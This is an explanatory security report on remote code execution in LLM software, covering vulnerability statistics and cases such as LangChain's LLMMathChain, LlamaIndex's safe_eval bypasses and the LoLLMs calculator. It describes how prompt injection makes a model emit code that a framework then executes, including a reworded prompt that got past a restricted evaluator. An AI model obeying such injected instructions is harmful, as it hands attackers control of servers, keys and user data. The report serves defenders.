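# Remote code execution flaws in LLM software, and the security practices skipped when AI is deployed quickly

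## What is remote code execution, and what software does an LLM application run on?

Remote code execution (RCE) is an attacker's ability to run code of their choice on a machine over a network. Some of the flaws that allow it are errors in memory handling, in which a program writes past the end of the space it reserved for some data and overwrites something that determines which instruction runs next. In others, a program accepts text or a file as data, then passes it to a component that runs it as instructions. Both kinds are possible because most computers keep instructions and data in the same memory and make no general distinction between them.

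A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots, coding assistants and document-search tools put such a model inside a lot of ordinary server software, much of it open source. Remote code execution is mainly a problem of that software. Research on LLM security has mostly looked at the model, for instance at prompts that get past its refusals. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the software around the model has had less attention.

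### What an attacker gains

An attacker's code runs with the permissions of the program it enters, so the attacker can read any file that program can read. If the program runs with administrator rights, the attacker controls the machine. Otherwise, the attacker may look for a second flaw that raises the permissions.

An attacker who can run code on an AI server tends to have access to valuable credentials, data and hardware. The server's settings often contain provider keys, the secret strings that authorise paid calls to a company hosting a model, and a thief can use them to make calls at the owner's expense. Cloud credentials can give access to storage and other machines. Prompts and chat logs contain what staff and customers typed, and the databases hold the documents that the application searches. An attacker can copy a model file, or alter it so that everyone who loads it later gets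 different answers or runs the attacker's code. An intruder can also use the graphics processors (GPUs), which cost a lot per hour, for their own work.

Wang and colleagues matched known flaws to services on the public internet and found that 35.5% of the flaws put model files at risk, 21.1% GPU resources and 18.1% sensitive datasets. Together, the three categories cover 60.9% of the flaws, which is less than the sum, so some flaws must fall into more than one category. The researchers inferred these risks from the flaws and did not count actual thefts.

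### CVE, CWE, CVSS and KEV

Four abbreviations turn up in nearly every report of a flaw.

- A CVE is the public identifier of one known vulnerability. The CVE Program's *Terminology* page describes it as a unique, alphanumeric label, which lets different organisations be sure they are discussing the same flaw.
- A CWE is a numbered class of software weakness. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from the non-profit that maintains the list, explains that a vulnerability is a specific instance of a weakness in a specific product, so one CWE can lie behind many CVEs.
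- CVSS is a severity score from 0 to 10. NIST, the US standards agency, rates 9.0 and above as critical in versions 3 and 4 of the system.
- The KEV catalog is the list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited that the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps. An entry needs a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*.

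ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a flaw in llama.cpp, an open-source engine for running models on one's own machines. It lists the weakness as CWE-787 (writing outside the intended memory) and the severity as 9.3 under CVSS 4.0, and notes that the flaw is not in the KEV catalog. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same flaw a score of 9.8. The higher score probably comes from CVSS 3.1, which uses a different formula, so it's worth checking the version before comparing scores.

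A flaw can be easy to exploit and still be missing from the KEV catalog, because CISA doesn't count scanning for vulnerable machines or a researcher's published demonstration as exploitation. It does count an attack on a decoy system. Since June 2026, when CISA (2026) issued a directive on patching, four factors have decided how fast US federal agencies must patch a flaw: whether it is in the catalog, whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much technical damage a successful exploit causes.

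### The layers of an LLM application

Wang and colleagues divide the software into a data layer, a model layer and an application layer. The table divides it into smaller parts and names one product for each. The last column lists what the operator has to trust for that part to be safe.

| Part | Example | What it does | What the operator has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model files and hubs | Hugging Face | A hub where people publish and download models. A download holds the model's numerical weights, usually with settings and templates | The publisher, and the library that reads the files |
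| Inference server | vLLM | Loads a model and answers requests to it | The model file, and every machine that can send a request |
| Gateway | LiteLLM | Passes requests to several model providers in one format and holds the providers' keys | Every application and administrator with access |
| Application framework | LangChain | Supplies ready-made parts for prompts, document search and model calls | The text that comes back from the model |
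| Workflow builder | Langflow | Lets people assemble an application from connected blocks | Everyone who can create, edit or import a workflow |
| Agent | AutoGPT | Has a model choose one action after another until a task is done | The model's choices, and any text it reads on the way |
| Tool server | Composio | Offers functions that a model can call, such as a database lookup | The arguments in each call, and whoever wrote the tools |
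| Experiment tracker | TensorBoard | Displays records of training runs in a browser | The log files, and everyone who can open the page |

Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data sources. Most applications that answer questions about documents also use a vector database, such as Qdrant, to find passages close in meaning to the question, which the application then adds to the prompt.

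Few companies run every part. A company that rents a hosted model has no model file or inference server of its own to defend, but it still has provider keys, which a gateway gathers in one place. LiteLLM is a popular gateway, and *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported flaws in it that could affect millions of users.

Some products also fit more than one row. Ollama, for instance, both downloads and serves models, and several workflow builders include agents. For a defender, knowing which trust assumptions in the last column apply to a product matters more than knowing which row it belongs to.

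### Following one question through the system

Suppose a sales manager asks the company chatbot, "What did we sell in the north last quarter?" The database holds three monthly figures, 1,200, 950 and 1,430, and the right answer is their sum, 3,580.

Security engineers call a place where data enters a program a source. Here, the source is the manager's message. A sink is a point in the program where data can do harm, such as a call that evaluates text as code. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1*, an introduction to automated code review, stresses that a dangerous function isn't a vulnerability on its own, since many have safe uses. A vulnerability requires a path along which untrusted data travels from a source to a sink without an adequate check.

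The third term is the trust boundary, the line where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of a system. Data should be checked when it crosses that line. MITRE's *CWE-501* warns against mixing trusted and untrusted data in one structure, because programmers then lose track of which data they have checked.

**The server endpoint.** The question arrives at an endpoint, an address where a program accepts requests. Network binding is one of two settings that largely determine who can send one. A server bound to localhost accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. A server bound to all network interfaces accepts them from any machine that can reach it, which may mean the office network or, with no firewall in between, the whole internet. A flaw that is a nuisance on a server bound to localhost can therefore be an emergency on one bound to all interfaces. The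 Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported such a flaw in LMCache, which stores intermediate results so that inference servers can reuse them. The flaw let strangers run code when the LMCache server was bound to a routable address, meaning one that other machines can reach.

The second setting is authentication, the check on who is calling before the server does anything. "Unauthenticated" in a flaw's description means an attacker needs no account. A login helps only as long as the check works. One of two critical flaws fixed in Langflow 1.13.0 let attackers bypass the check, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

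The chatbot's endpoint should treat the manager's message only as text. But the server behind it may have other endpoints for editing a workflow, loading a model or sharing work between machines. If one of them leads to a sink, an attacker can bypass the chatbot. Defenders therefore need a list of everything the server accepts, including through endpoints that ordinary users never see.

**The prompt.** The application now combines the operator's instructions, a description of the sales database and the manager's question into one prompt, and may add passages from company documents. This is close to the mixture that MITRE warns about, and it is hard to avoid here because the model receives everything as a single stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker can type that text into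 the chat or leave it in a document that the application later retrieves.

Prompt injection alone changes only the model's output. It leads to code execution when a later part of the application passes that output to a function that can run it as code.

The gateway sends the prompt to the company's inference server, which loaded its model file earlier, probably when it started. Loading that file could also have turned data into code. The source here is the hub, and the sink is the library that rebuilds the model from the stored bytes, since some formats, including Python's built-in pickle, can call functions while a program reads them. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, reported a flaw of this general kind, in which a malicious model led to RCE. Wang and colleagues describe another risk in the files that come with the weights, where prompt templates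 in a model's configuration can run code when the server fills them in. They recommend using such resources only from trusted publishers or processing them in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach.

A malicious model file can do damage before any user logs in, so the danger doesn't depend on what the manager types, and filtering chat messages wouldn't prevent it.

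**The model's output.** Suppose the application looks up the three monthly figures, puts them in the prompt and asks the model for a calculation. The model writes `1200 + 950 + 1430`. If the application passes that line to Python's `eval` function, which evaluates text as code, the manager gets 3,580. But `eval` would also have run other Python code, and the model may have just read an attacker's instructions. MITRE's *CWE-94* describes this flaw, called code injection, in which a program builds code from outside input without neutralising the parts that could change what the code does.

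The same MITRE entry includes an example that applies to the chatbot, a script that reads numbers separated by commas, evaluates the input as Python and adds them up. The safe version splits the input at the commas and converts each piece to an integer. Anything that isn't a whole number causes an error, and a valid list gives the same total as before. The chatbot application could likewise prompt the model for only the three figures, convert them the same way and do the addition itself. This would remove the sink without losing anything the manager cares about.

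**The tool call.** Many applications would have the model request a tool here instead. The model's reply then names a function, say `sales_total`, with the region "north" and the quarter as arguments, and the tool server carries out the request. If the server pastes the region into a database query or a system command, the argument has reached a sink. Checking only that the region consists of letters is not enough, because, as MITRE points out, a value can have the right form and still be wrong. MITRE recommends accepting only values on a list of known good ones, which is short in this case because a company has a handful of sales regions. The tool should also pass the value to the database separately from the query, so that the database never reads it as part of a command.

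The tool's reply can also bring untrusted text into the prompt. If the sales table has a comments column that customers can fill in, and the tool returns whole rows, the customers' words go into the next prompt. A customer who has never seen the chatbot can attempt a prompt injection this way. Replies from an outside model provider are also untrusted input. MITRE's examples of code injection include an LLM framework that evaluated a crafted response from a hosting provider as code.

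Tools that search code for unsafe data paths can fail to track data through a model. GitHub explains that simple data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, and loses track of it once the program joins it to other text. Taint tracking, a more permissive method, marks the input as untrusted and applies the same mark to the combined text. A model's answer may not share any words with the message that shaped it, so a tool may need a rule that carries the mark across the model call. Users can normally add such rules. The cautious rule is to trust the answer no more than the least trusted text in the prompt. In the sales example, that text is the customer's comment, even though the person asking was an employee with a valid login.

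## Which kinds of flaw are found in AI software, and how common is each?

The chatbot example had several places where data could end up running as code. Two studies have counted how often real software goes wrong in such places. Wang and colleagues labelled 529 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 security advisories from GitHub's public database. Both studies found mostly familiar programming mistakes, but they seem to disagree about whether LLM software also has new kinds of flaw.

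### What 529 vulnerabilities look like

Wang and colleagues started with 567 popular, actively maintained projects on GitHub. They collected 4,157 reports from public databases, four security companies and huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. They removed duplicates, reports on unrelated software and anything older than November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Two researchers labelled each remaining report by hand, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two was only moderate at first (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but rose to 0.91 after the guidelines were clarified.

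About half of the flaws (50.3%) were in the application layer, 42.7% were in the model layer, and the remaining 7% were in the data layer. The application and model layers had nearly the same number of flaws per project (7.2 and 7.3), so the application layer had the most flaws mainly because the sample includes more application projects. The name "model layer" is a little misleading, because more than half of its 226 flaws were in logging and operations tools, the dashboards teams use to monitor their models, and only 21 were in model-serving software.

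The researchers sorted the causes into traditional flaws, which occur in all sorts of software, and flaws specific to LLMs.

| Kind | Root cause | Flaws | Share | What typically happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | Path traversal | 121 | 22.9% | A file name from outside leads the program out of its intended folder |
| Traditional | Injection | 91 | 17.2% | Outside text becomes part of a command, a query, code or a web page |
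| Traditional | Improper access control | 76 | 14.4% | Someone can use a function meant for others |
| Traditional | Externally controlled reference | 43 | 8.1% | An outsider chooses an address that the server then contacts |
| Traditional | Calculation and exception errors | 32 | 6.1% | The program reads or writes outside the intended memory, or divides by zero |
| Traditional | Uncontrolled resource use | 23 | 4.4% | A request uses up memory or processor time |
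| Traditional | Other | 45 | 8.5% | Various |
| LLM-specific | Handling of LLM resources | 54 | 10.2% | A model file, prompt template or dataset does harm when the program loads it |
| LLM-specific | Unvalidated model output | 24 | 4.5% | The program runs or displays what the model wrote without checking it |
| LLM-specific | Workflow corruption | 16 | 3.0% | A user can edit prompts that belong to another organisation |
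| LLM-specific | Distributed training | 4 | 0.8% | One machine in a training cluster makes another run code |

Of the flaws in the table, 431 (81.5%) are traditional and 98 (18.5%) are specific to LLMs. Unsafe model loading is the largest LLM-specific group, with 28 cases of insecure deserialisation. Only 24 recorded flaws needed a model's output in the attack, fewer than the attention to prompt injection might suggest, and 11 of those ended in code or command injection.

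### How many running services had a known flaw

Wang and colleagues also estimated how many servers on the public internet had these problems. They took the 233 flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely, which affected 21 projects, and searched for those projects with FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected services. FOFA listed 353,211 addresses, but only 63,243 responded when the researchers contacted them.

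Many products show their version number to any visitor, and the researchers compared that number with the affected versions listed in security advisories. For example, a server showing version 1.3 counts as affected if an advisory lists everything before 1.4 as vulnerable. On this basis, 28,870 of the live services, or 45.6%, had at least one remotely exploitable flaw.

Version matching is a sensible method at this scale, because testing each server would mean attacking strangers' machines. But it counts a server as vulnerable even if the operator has switched off the vulnerable feature, protected it with a login, or patched the code without changing the version number. Such cases would make 45.6% too high. Unreported flaws would make it too low, and the researchers accept that their matching may produce errors in both directions. The method also doesn't show whether anyone had attacked the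 servers.

"Remotely exploitable" is also broader than remote code execution, since it includes flaws that only crash a service or expose files. A better measure of code execution is the combined 1,165 services affected by two flaws in RAGFlow, a document-search framework.

The average also combines products with very different rates. Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify account for 91.6% of the vulnerable services. About 76% of live Open WebUI services had a matching flaw, compared with 68% for Ollama, 55% for Dify and about 10% for the other 18 projects together. Operators would therefore learn more from checking their own product's version than from the average. The scan also covers only one point in time, so newer counts are a better guide to current exposure.

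The severity figures count service-flaw pairs, so one server with five known flaws counts as five pairs. The researchers found 133,411 pairs, or between four and five per vulnerable service, and rated 6.0% of them critical and 64.7% high. Servers that nobody has updated for a long time weigh heavily in these shares. The 35.5% for model files at risk is also a share of pairs, but only of the 81,294 that affect models, datasets, GPUs or the availability of the service. As a share of all pairs, it would be about 22%.

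### What GitHub's advisories add

An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw, the affected versions and usually a CWE number for the weakness. Shifat and colleagues searched those from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". The 295 matches carried 99 different CWE numbers, and the most frequent were:

- code injection (CWE-94), 24
- command injection (CWE-77), 22
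- deserialisation of untrusted data (CWE-502), 22
- operating-system command injection (CWE-78), 19
- cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, 19
- path traversal (CWE-22), 18

The two CWE numbers for command injection cover closely related errors, and together they probably appear in more advisories than code injection does. However, an advisory can have several CWE numbers, so adding the two counts may include some advisories twice.

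Keyword searches bring in some irrelevant cases. The researchers reviewed the 133 affected packages and found that 33 had little to do with LLMs. These packages account for 35 of the 295 advisories, and the counts above include them. About two-thirds of the advisories were critical or high in severity, and around a fifth had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

They then drew 100 advisories at random from the other 260 and labelled them using a second scheme, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks for developers. Its LLM list describes how an application as a whole can go wrong, such as through excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom to act than is safe.

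Supply chain was the most common label, on 44 advisories, followed by excessive agency (20), prompt injection (18), sensitive information disclosure (17), unbounded consumption (17) and improper output handling (12). The supply-chain figure is hard to interpret because the label covers risks from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies, and almost any flaw in a library is a dependency risk to whoever installs it. The 44 advisories had 37 different CWE numbers, so the label is little help in identifying what was wrong in the code.

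Of the 12 advisories about output handling, 10 also had the prompt-injection label, and seven of those 10 had the excessive-agency label as well. In those seven cases, an attacker's text could influence the model, the program did not properly check the model's output, and a tool had enough power to act on it. Shifat and colleagues describe one such advisory, in which the attacker's prompt shaped the arguments of a tool call and the application passed them to a component that executed them.

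### The OWASP list is a ranking of concern

Shifat and colleagues used the 2025 edition of the list. OWASP (2026) published a new one in August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives its order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
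8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

A vote among practitioners made up three-quarters of the ranking and incident data one quarter, according to the security company ReversingLabs, so these positions don't show how common each flaw is. The project had collected 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten by number of incidents alone.

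OWASP says fewer successful prompt injection attacks reach a public database because teams work hard to stop them. That may be right, but incident counts can't confirm it, because a lack of serious attacks would also produce a low number. The count may also be low because vulnerability records tend to describe the coding error and leave out the prompt that triggered it.

Improper output handling fell from fifth place to last. It is probably the entry most relevant to code execution, and OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* lists remote code execution as one possible result. Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because other risks had become more urgent, and that output handling was still unsafe.

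### Are the flaws new?

Wang and colleagues call 18.5% of the flaws they studied specific to LLMs, while Shifat and colleagues found no new class of weakness. These results can both be right because the two groups classified different things.

The malicious model file in the chatbot example exploits unsafe deserialisation, a type of coding error much older than LLMs. Wang and colleagues count such cases as LLM-specific because the affected resource is a model. The attack comes through a public hub, so an analyst using the OWASP list would probably classify it as a supply chain problem.

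Studies differ on how to classify template injection, in which a template runs code as the server fills it in. Wang and colleagues classify a template injection in LiteLLM, where the template came from a model's configuration file, as LLM-specific. Shifat and colleagues discuss one in the package spacy-llm as an example of CWE-94, ordinary code injection. Wang and colleagues also list template injection among the traditional flaws when no LLM resource is involved.

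The share of flaws specific to LLMs therefore depends a lot on the criterion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their 16 workflow flaws come from traditional kinds of attack, and without them the share falls to 15.5%. If only flaws in which the attack passes through a model's output are counted, the share is 4.5%. If flaws were classified by coding error alone, it would be close to zero.

The rules for assigning CWE numbers also make a new class unlikely to show up in advisories. MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers unvalidated AI output, but MITRE discourages analysts from using it for real vulnerabilities. It recommends CWE-94 if a program feeds a model's output directly to a component that runs code. Prompt injection has had its own number, *CWE-1427*, since November 2024, and MITRE allows analysts to use it, but classifies it as a subtype of command injection. MITRE's advice under CWE-1426 is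 still to record most prompt injection as plain command injection, so analysts who follow it will file a new route of attack under an old number.

The absence of new classes of flaw in the advisories is weak evidence about how attacks work, but better evidence about the code. MITRE's *CWE-1448*, a 2026 overview of weaknesses in AI products, supports the conclusion about the code. It lists four weaknesses that are specific to AI and 13 that are common in other software. According to the overview, many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

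Some researchers record more than one property of each flaw instead of choosing one. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 advisories for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, both by the part of the system affected and by the attacker's technique. This seems the most practical approach. A programmer writing a fix mainly needs to know the coding error, but someone deciding which downloads to allow, or which tools a model may use, needs to know which resource was involved and what route the attack took.

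### How far to trust the counts

Of the 529 flaws that Wang and colleagues studied, 348 (about two-thirds) came from huntr, a bug-bounty platform. People who are paid per finding have good reason to look at the products a platform covers and to report flaws that are quick to find and demonstrate. Path traversal often fits that description, which might partly explain why it comes first in the root-cause table.

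A comparison with software in general supports the same conclusion. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes involving AI agents, includes a reference group of 13,199 other GitHub advisories. Path traversal made up 7.4% of these and code injection 3.5%. The table below compares these figures with those from the two studies of LLM software.

| Sample | Path traversal | Code injection |
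| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub advisories in general | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| GitHub advisories that mention LLMs | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| The 529 flaws, mostly from huntr | 22.9% | 3.8% |

In the LLM advisories, code injection is more than twice as common as in the reference group, and path traversal is slightly less common. In the mostly huntr sample, path traversal is about three times as common, while code injection is near the general level. Adding the 11 cases in which prompt injection led to code or command injection raises code injection's share of that sample to 5.9%. LLM software may be unusually prone to code injection, but the evidence comes mostly from one sample of 295.

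The most common type of flaw differs in other samples. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined the third-party packages that 52 open-source LLMs depend on and found that denial of service was the most common, at 32.5%. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) used Reddit posts and GitHub issues about OpenClaw instead of formal advisories, and found that access problems were the largest group, at 35.3% of the weaknesses.

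Many security problems also never receive a CVE. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, of which fewer than 0.1% had a CVE number. The share of flaws without a CVE may be different, because a discussion isn't necessarily about a vulnerability and several may concern the same one. Still, the figures suggest that a product may have few CVEs because it has had little formal scrutiny.

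### Which flaws run code directly

Most of the recorded flaws don't let an attacker run code on the server by themselves. In the data from Wang and colleagues, 93 of the 529 flaws (about 18%) belong to classes that normally do: code injection, command injection, unsafe model loading, template injection, prompt injection that ends in code or commands, and the distributed-training flaws. This is a rough minimum, since the "other" row contains some further deserialisation flaws. In the data from Shifat and colleagues, at most 87 of the 295 advisories (29%) list the CWE numbers for code injection, command injection or deserialisation.

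Many memory errors only crash the program. Wang and colleagues describe one such flaw in ggml, a library that reads model files. Others let an attacker take control, like the llama.cpp flaw with a severity score above 9.

The remaining classes of flaw can still help an attacker achieve remote code execution. A path traversal flaw that only allows reading may reveal a password or a provider key. If it also allows writing, the attacker may be able to replace a file that the server later runs. Some AI tools contain functions designed to run code, and if authentication is missing, strangers may be able to use them. Server-side request forgery lets an attacker make the server contact an address the attacker chooses, which can be an internal service that trusts any caller on the same network. Cross-site scripting runs code in a visitor's browser, and if that visitor is an administrator, the script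 may be able to use the administrator's access.

CVSS scores are usually assigned to each flaw separately, so two moderate flaws that an attacker can combine can be more dangerous than either score reflects. A defender who patches only the flaws labelled "remote code execution" may leave in place the flaw that an attacker would exploit first.

The table lists the flaw classes that matter most for code execution, with counts from the two studies. A dash means that the researchers gave no separate count or that the class was not among the ten most frequent.

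| Class | What goes wrong | Usual CWE | Of 529 flaws | Of 295 advisories | Does it run code on the server? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model output run as code | The application executes text that the model wrote | CWE-94, CWE-77 | 11 | – | Yes |
| Code injection | A server or workflow builder evaluates outside text as code | CWE-94, CWE-95 | 20 | 24 | Yes |
| Command injection | Outside text becomes part of a system command, for instance through a tool's arguments | CWE-77, CWE-78 | 23 | 22 and 19 | Yes |
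| Unsafe deserialisation | Reading a model file or a message calls functions chosen by an attacker | CWE-502 | 28 in model loading | 22 | Yes |
| Template injection | A prompt template contains instructions that the server runs | CWE-1336, CWE-94 | 7 in prompt templates | – | Yes |
| Memory errors in model parsing | A malformed model file corrupts the memory of the program that reads it | CWE-787 and others | 6 | – | Sometimes |
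| Path traversal | A file name leads outside the intended folder | CWE-22 | 121, plus 3 in model files | 18 | Only if the attacker can write a file that the server later runs or loads |
| Missing or broken access control | A stranger or ordinary user reaches a restricted function | CWE-306, CWE-862 | 76, plus 13 in LLM workflows | – | Only if the function can run code |

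## How can text written by a model end up running as code?

The danger in the sales chatbot came from passing the model's reply to an evaluator, a component that executes text as a program, such as Python's `eval`. Developers often do this on purpose, because a model may get a long calculation wrong but write a correct short program for it. Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, describe the usual sequence:

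1. A user types a question into a web page.
2. The framework puts the question into a prompt template that asks the model for code to answer it.
3. The model returns the code.
4. The framework runs the code on the server.
5. The web page shows the user the result.

The weak point is step 4. An attacker can influence the model's reply through the prompt, and many products run that reply without any check. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* traces the error to an assumption that the template will limit the model to writing code for the intended task. If it did, the reply would be nearly as safe as code the developer had written.

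### A calculator that can only calculate

*Anatomy of an LLM RCE* (Reiner, 2024) traces this path through a calculator feature in LoLLMs, a program that gives access to many models. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, describes a function called `calculate` that takes an expression. To request a calculation, the model replies with a short structured block containing the function's name and the expression. LoLLMs extracts the block, looks up the function and calls it.

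The function then passed the expression to Python's `eval`. The developer had tried to make this safe by removing Python's built-in functions and allowing only names from the maths module. But Python objects are connected to one another, so an expression can reach powerful functions without using the removed names. Reiner's first two requests to the model failed, but a reworded one got a command to run on the server. LoLLMs has since fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-6982.

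A calculator doesn't need a general evaluator. The version below parses the expression into a tree and computes the answer itself, using four operations.

```python
import ast, operator

OPERATIONS = {
    ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
    ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv,
}

def calculate(text):
    if len(text) > 200:
        raise ValueError("Expression too long")
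    return compute(ast.parse(text, mode="eval").body)

def compute(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATIONS:
        return OPERATIONS[type(node.op)](compute(node.left), compute(node.right))
    raise ValueError("Only numbers and + - * / are allowed")
```

The `ast.parse` line only builds the tree and runs nothing, even though it contains the word "eval". The table shows what the two approaches do with the same text.

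| Text from the model | Python's `eval` | Arithmetic-only version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `(1200 + 950 + 1430) / 3` | About 1,193.3 | About 1,193.3 |
| `max(1200, 950, 1430)` | 1430 | Error |
| `"north".upper()` | `NORTH` | Error |

All three lines are harmless, but in the last two, `eval` called a function because the text contained a function call. The arithmetic-only version cannot call functions, but it also rejects some useful input, such as negative numbers and `max`, which a sales manager might reasonably want. A developer can add support for these one at a time. Powers are a bad choice to add, since a very short expression with powers can produce a number large enough to keep the processor busy for a long time.

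### Early cases in LangChain and LlamaIndex

One of the first public cases involved LLMMathChain, a LangChain component for answering maths questions asked in plain language, such as the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers. The model wrote Python to solve the problem, and the component ran it. NVIDIA's security testers replaced the maths problem with an instruction to repeat code they supplied. The model repeated the code, and the component ran it.

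Several people found the flaw independently. According to NVIDIA, someone reported it publicly on GitHub on January 30, 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain hadn't yet dealt with it. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), published on April 5, lists versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. NVIDIA gives the severity as 9.8 and says version 0.0.141 stopped the exploit its team had found.

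By July, LLMMathChain had a second flaw of the same kind. It now used numexpr, a library for numerical expressions, and Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that numexpr's `evaluate` function called Python's `eval` without adequately cleaning the input. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the patched version. A developer who replaces an evaluator with a library therefore needs to know how the library evaluates its input, since even a library meant only for numerical expressions may be able to run other code.

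LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to an organisation's own data, needed more rounds of fixes. Its PandasQueryEngine let people ask questions about a table. To answer them, the model wrote code for pandas, a Python library that handles tables, and LlamaIndex ran the code. OSV's *llama-index vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2023) rates the resulting flaw, CVE-2023-39662, as critical and lists versions up to 0.7.13 as affected.

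LlamaIndex's fix relied on a function called `safe_eval`, which checks the model's code before running it. GitLab's *CVE-2024-3271* (2024) reports that the function looked for underscores, and that attackers could write harmful code without them. OSV's *llama-index-core Prompt Injection vulnerability leading to Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) also describes a way around `safe_eval`, which it classes as a bypass of the 2023 fix.

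In August 2024, HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* reported that a list of permitted imports, which included pandas and several other large scientific libraries, had also failed. Permitting such large libraries allows far more than the few table operations the feature needs.

### Twenty flaws in 11 frameworks

Liu and colleagues published a systematic search for the pattern in October 2024. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts from functions that run code and works backwards through the calls until it reaches a function that application developers use. It doesn't track what happens to the data along the way, so the researchers checked each chain of calls by hand.

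They found 51 chains in 11 frameworks, 44 of which could run arbitrary code. These amounted to 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17. The vulnerabilities led to 13 CVEs, six with a severity of 9.8. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 flaws with a prompt alone, and the rest through a loaded file or a direct request to the server. Most chains were only a few calls long, so the bugs weren't subtle or buried deep in the code.

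A flaw in a framework doesn't show that any running application is exposed, so the researchers also tested 51 deployed apps, 24 with public source code and 27 without. A model may claim to have run code and make up a plausible result, so they set tasks that a model couldn't do without running code, such as computing the hash of a random string, and required correct answers to two out of three. Twenty of the 51 apps passed this test for code execution.

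Attacks succeeded against 17 of the 51 apps. Sixteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker changes a database query. The researchers could have taken full control of the server in 14 cases, and could get administrator rights in four of those. They also showed, on a local copy of one app, that an intruder could alter the answers other visitors see and record the provider keys those visitors enter.

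The one-in-three rate probably doesn't hold for LLM apps in general, because the team chose apps that seemed likely to use the vulnerable functions. It may also understate the danger for apps that do run code. Of the 34 apps that the researchers couldn't exploit, 13 malfunctioned and 10 weren't able to run code. Only two deliberately protected against generated code, by running it in the visitor's own browser. The rate is 80% if the 16 apps with remote code execution are counted against only the 20 that passed the test for running code.

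The success rate was 58.3% for apps with public source code and 11.1% for the others. The researchers attribute the gap to what an attacker can learn from the source code. But nine of the 27 apps without public source code couldn't run code at all, compared with one of the 24 with it, so part of the gap comes from which apps were selected.

Developers of eight of the 11 frameworks responded within a day or two, but fixes often took a long time. Some app developers added a protection within two hours, but seven reports to app developers were still unanswered when the study came out.

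### The same error in features that don't look like code execution

Later cases are harder to spot because the feature doesn't appear to run code. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Langroid, a framework for building agents. Langroid's LanceDocChatAgent answers questions about documents by having the model fill in a query plan, a form with fields for the parts of a search. One field holds a calculation on the table of results. Langroid passed that field to pandas' `eval` function, so an attacker who could influence the model could potentially run commands on the host (CVE-2025-46725). Liu and colleagues had already found a flaw in another Langroid agent, which answers questions about tables.

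The vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-9141, is in a tool-call parser, which turns the text of a model's tool request into a function name and arguments. Ma and colleagues use it as their example of software that handles a model's output unsafely while reading it. Defenders might overlook such a component if they think of vLLM as the program that serves the model and look for dangerous functions only in the application. Reading arguments requires a data format such as JSON, which can represent numbers, text and lists but cannot express a function call.

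In February 2026, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) recorded a code injection flaw with the maximum severity of 10. Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's framework for building agents. Microsoft (2026) places the flaw in the Python version's filter for an in-memory vector store. This filter narrows a document search, for example to one department. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* says Microsoft later discussed the flaw as an example of prompt injection leading to code execution.

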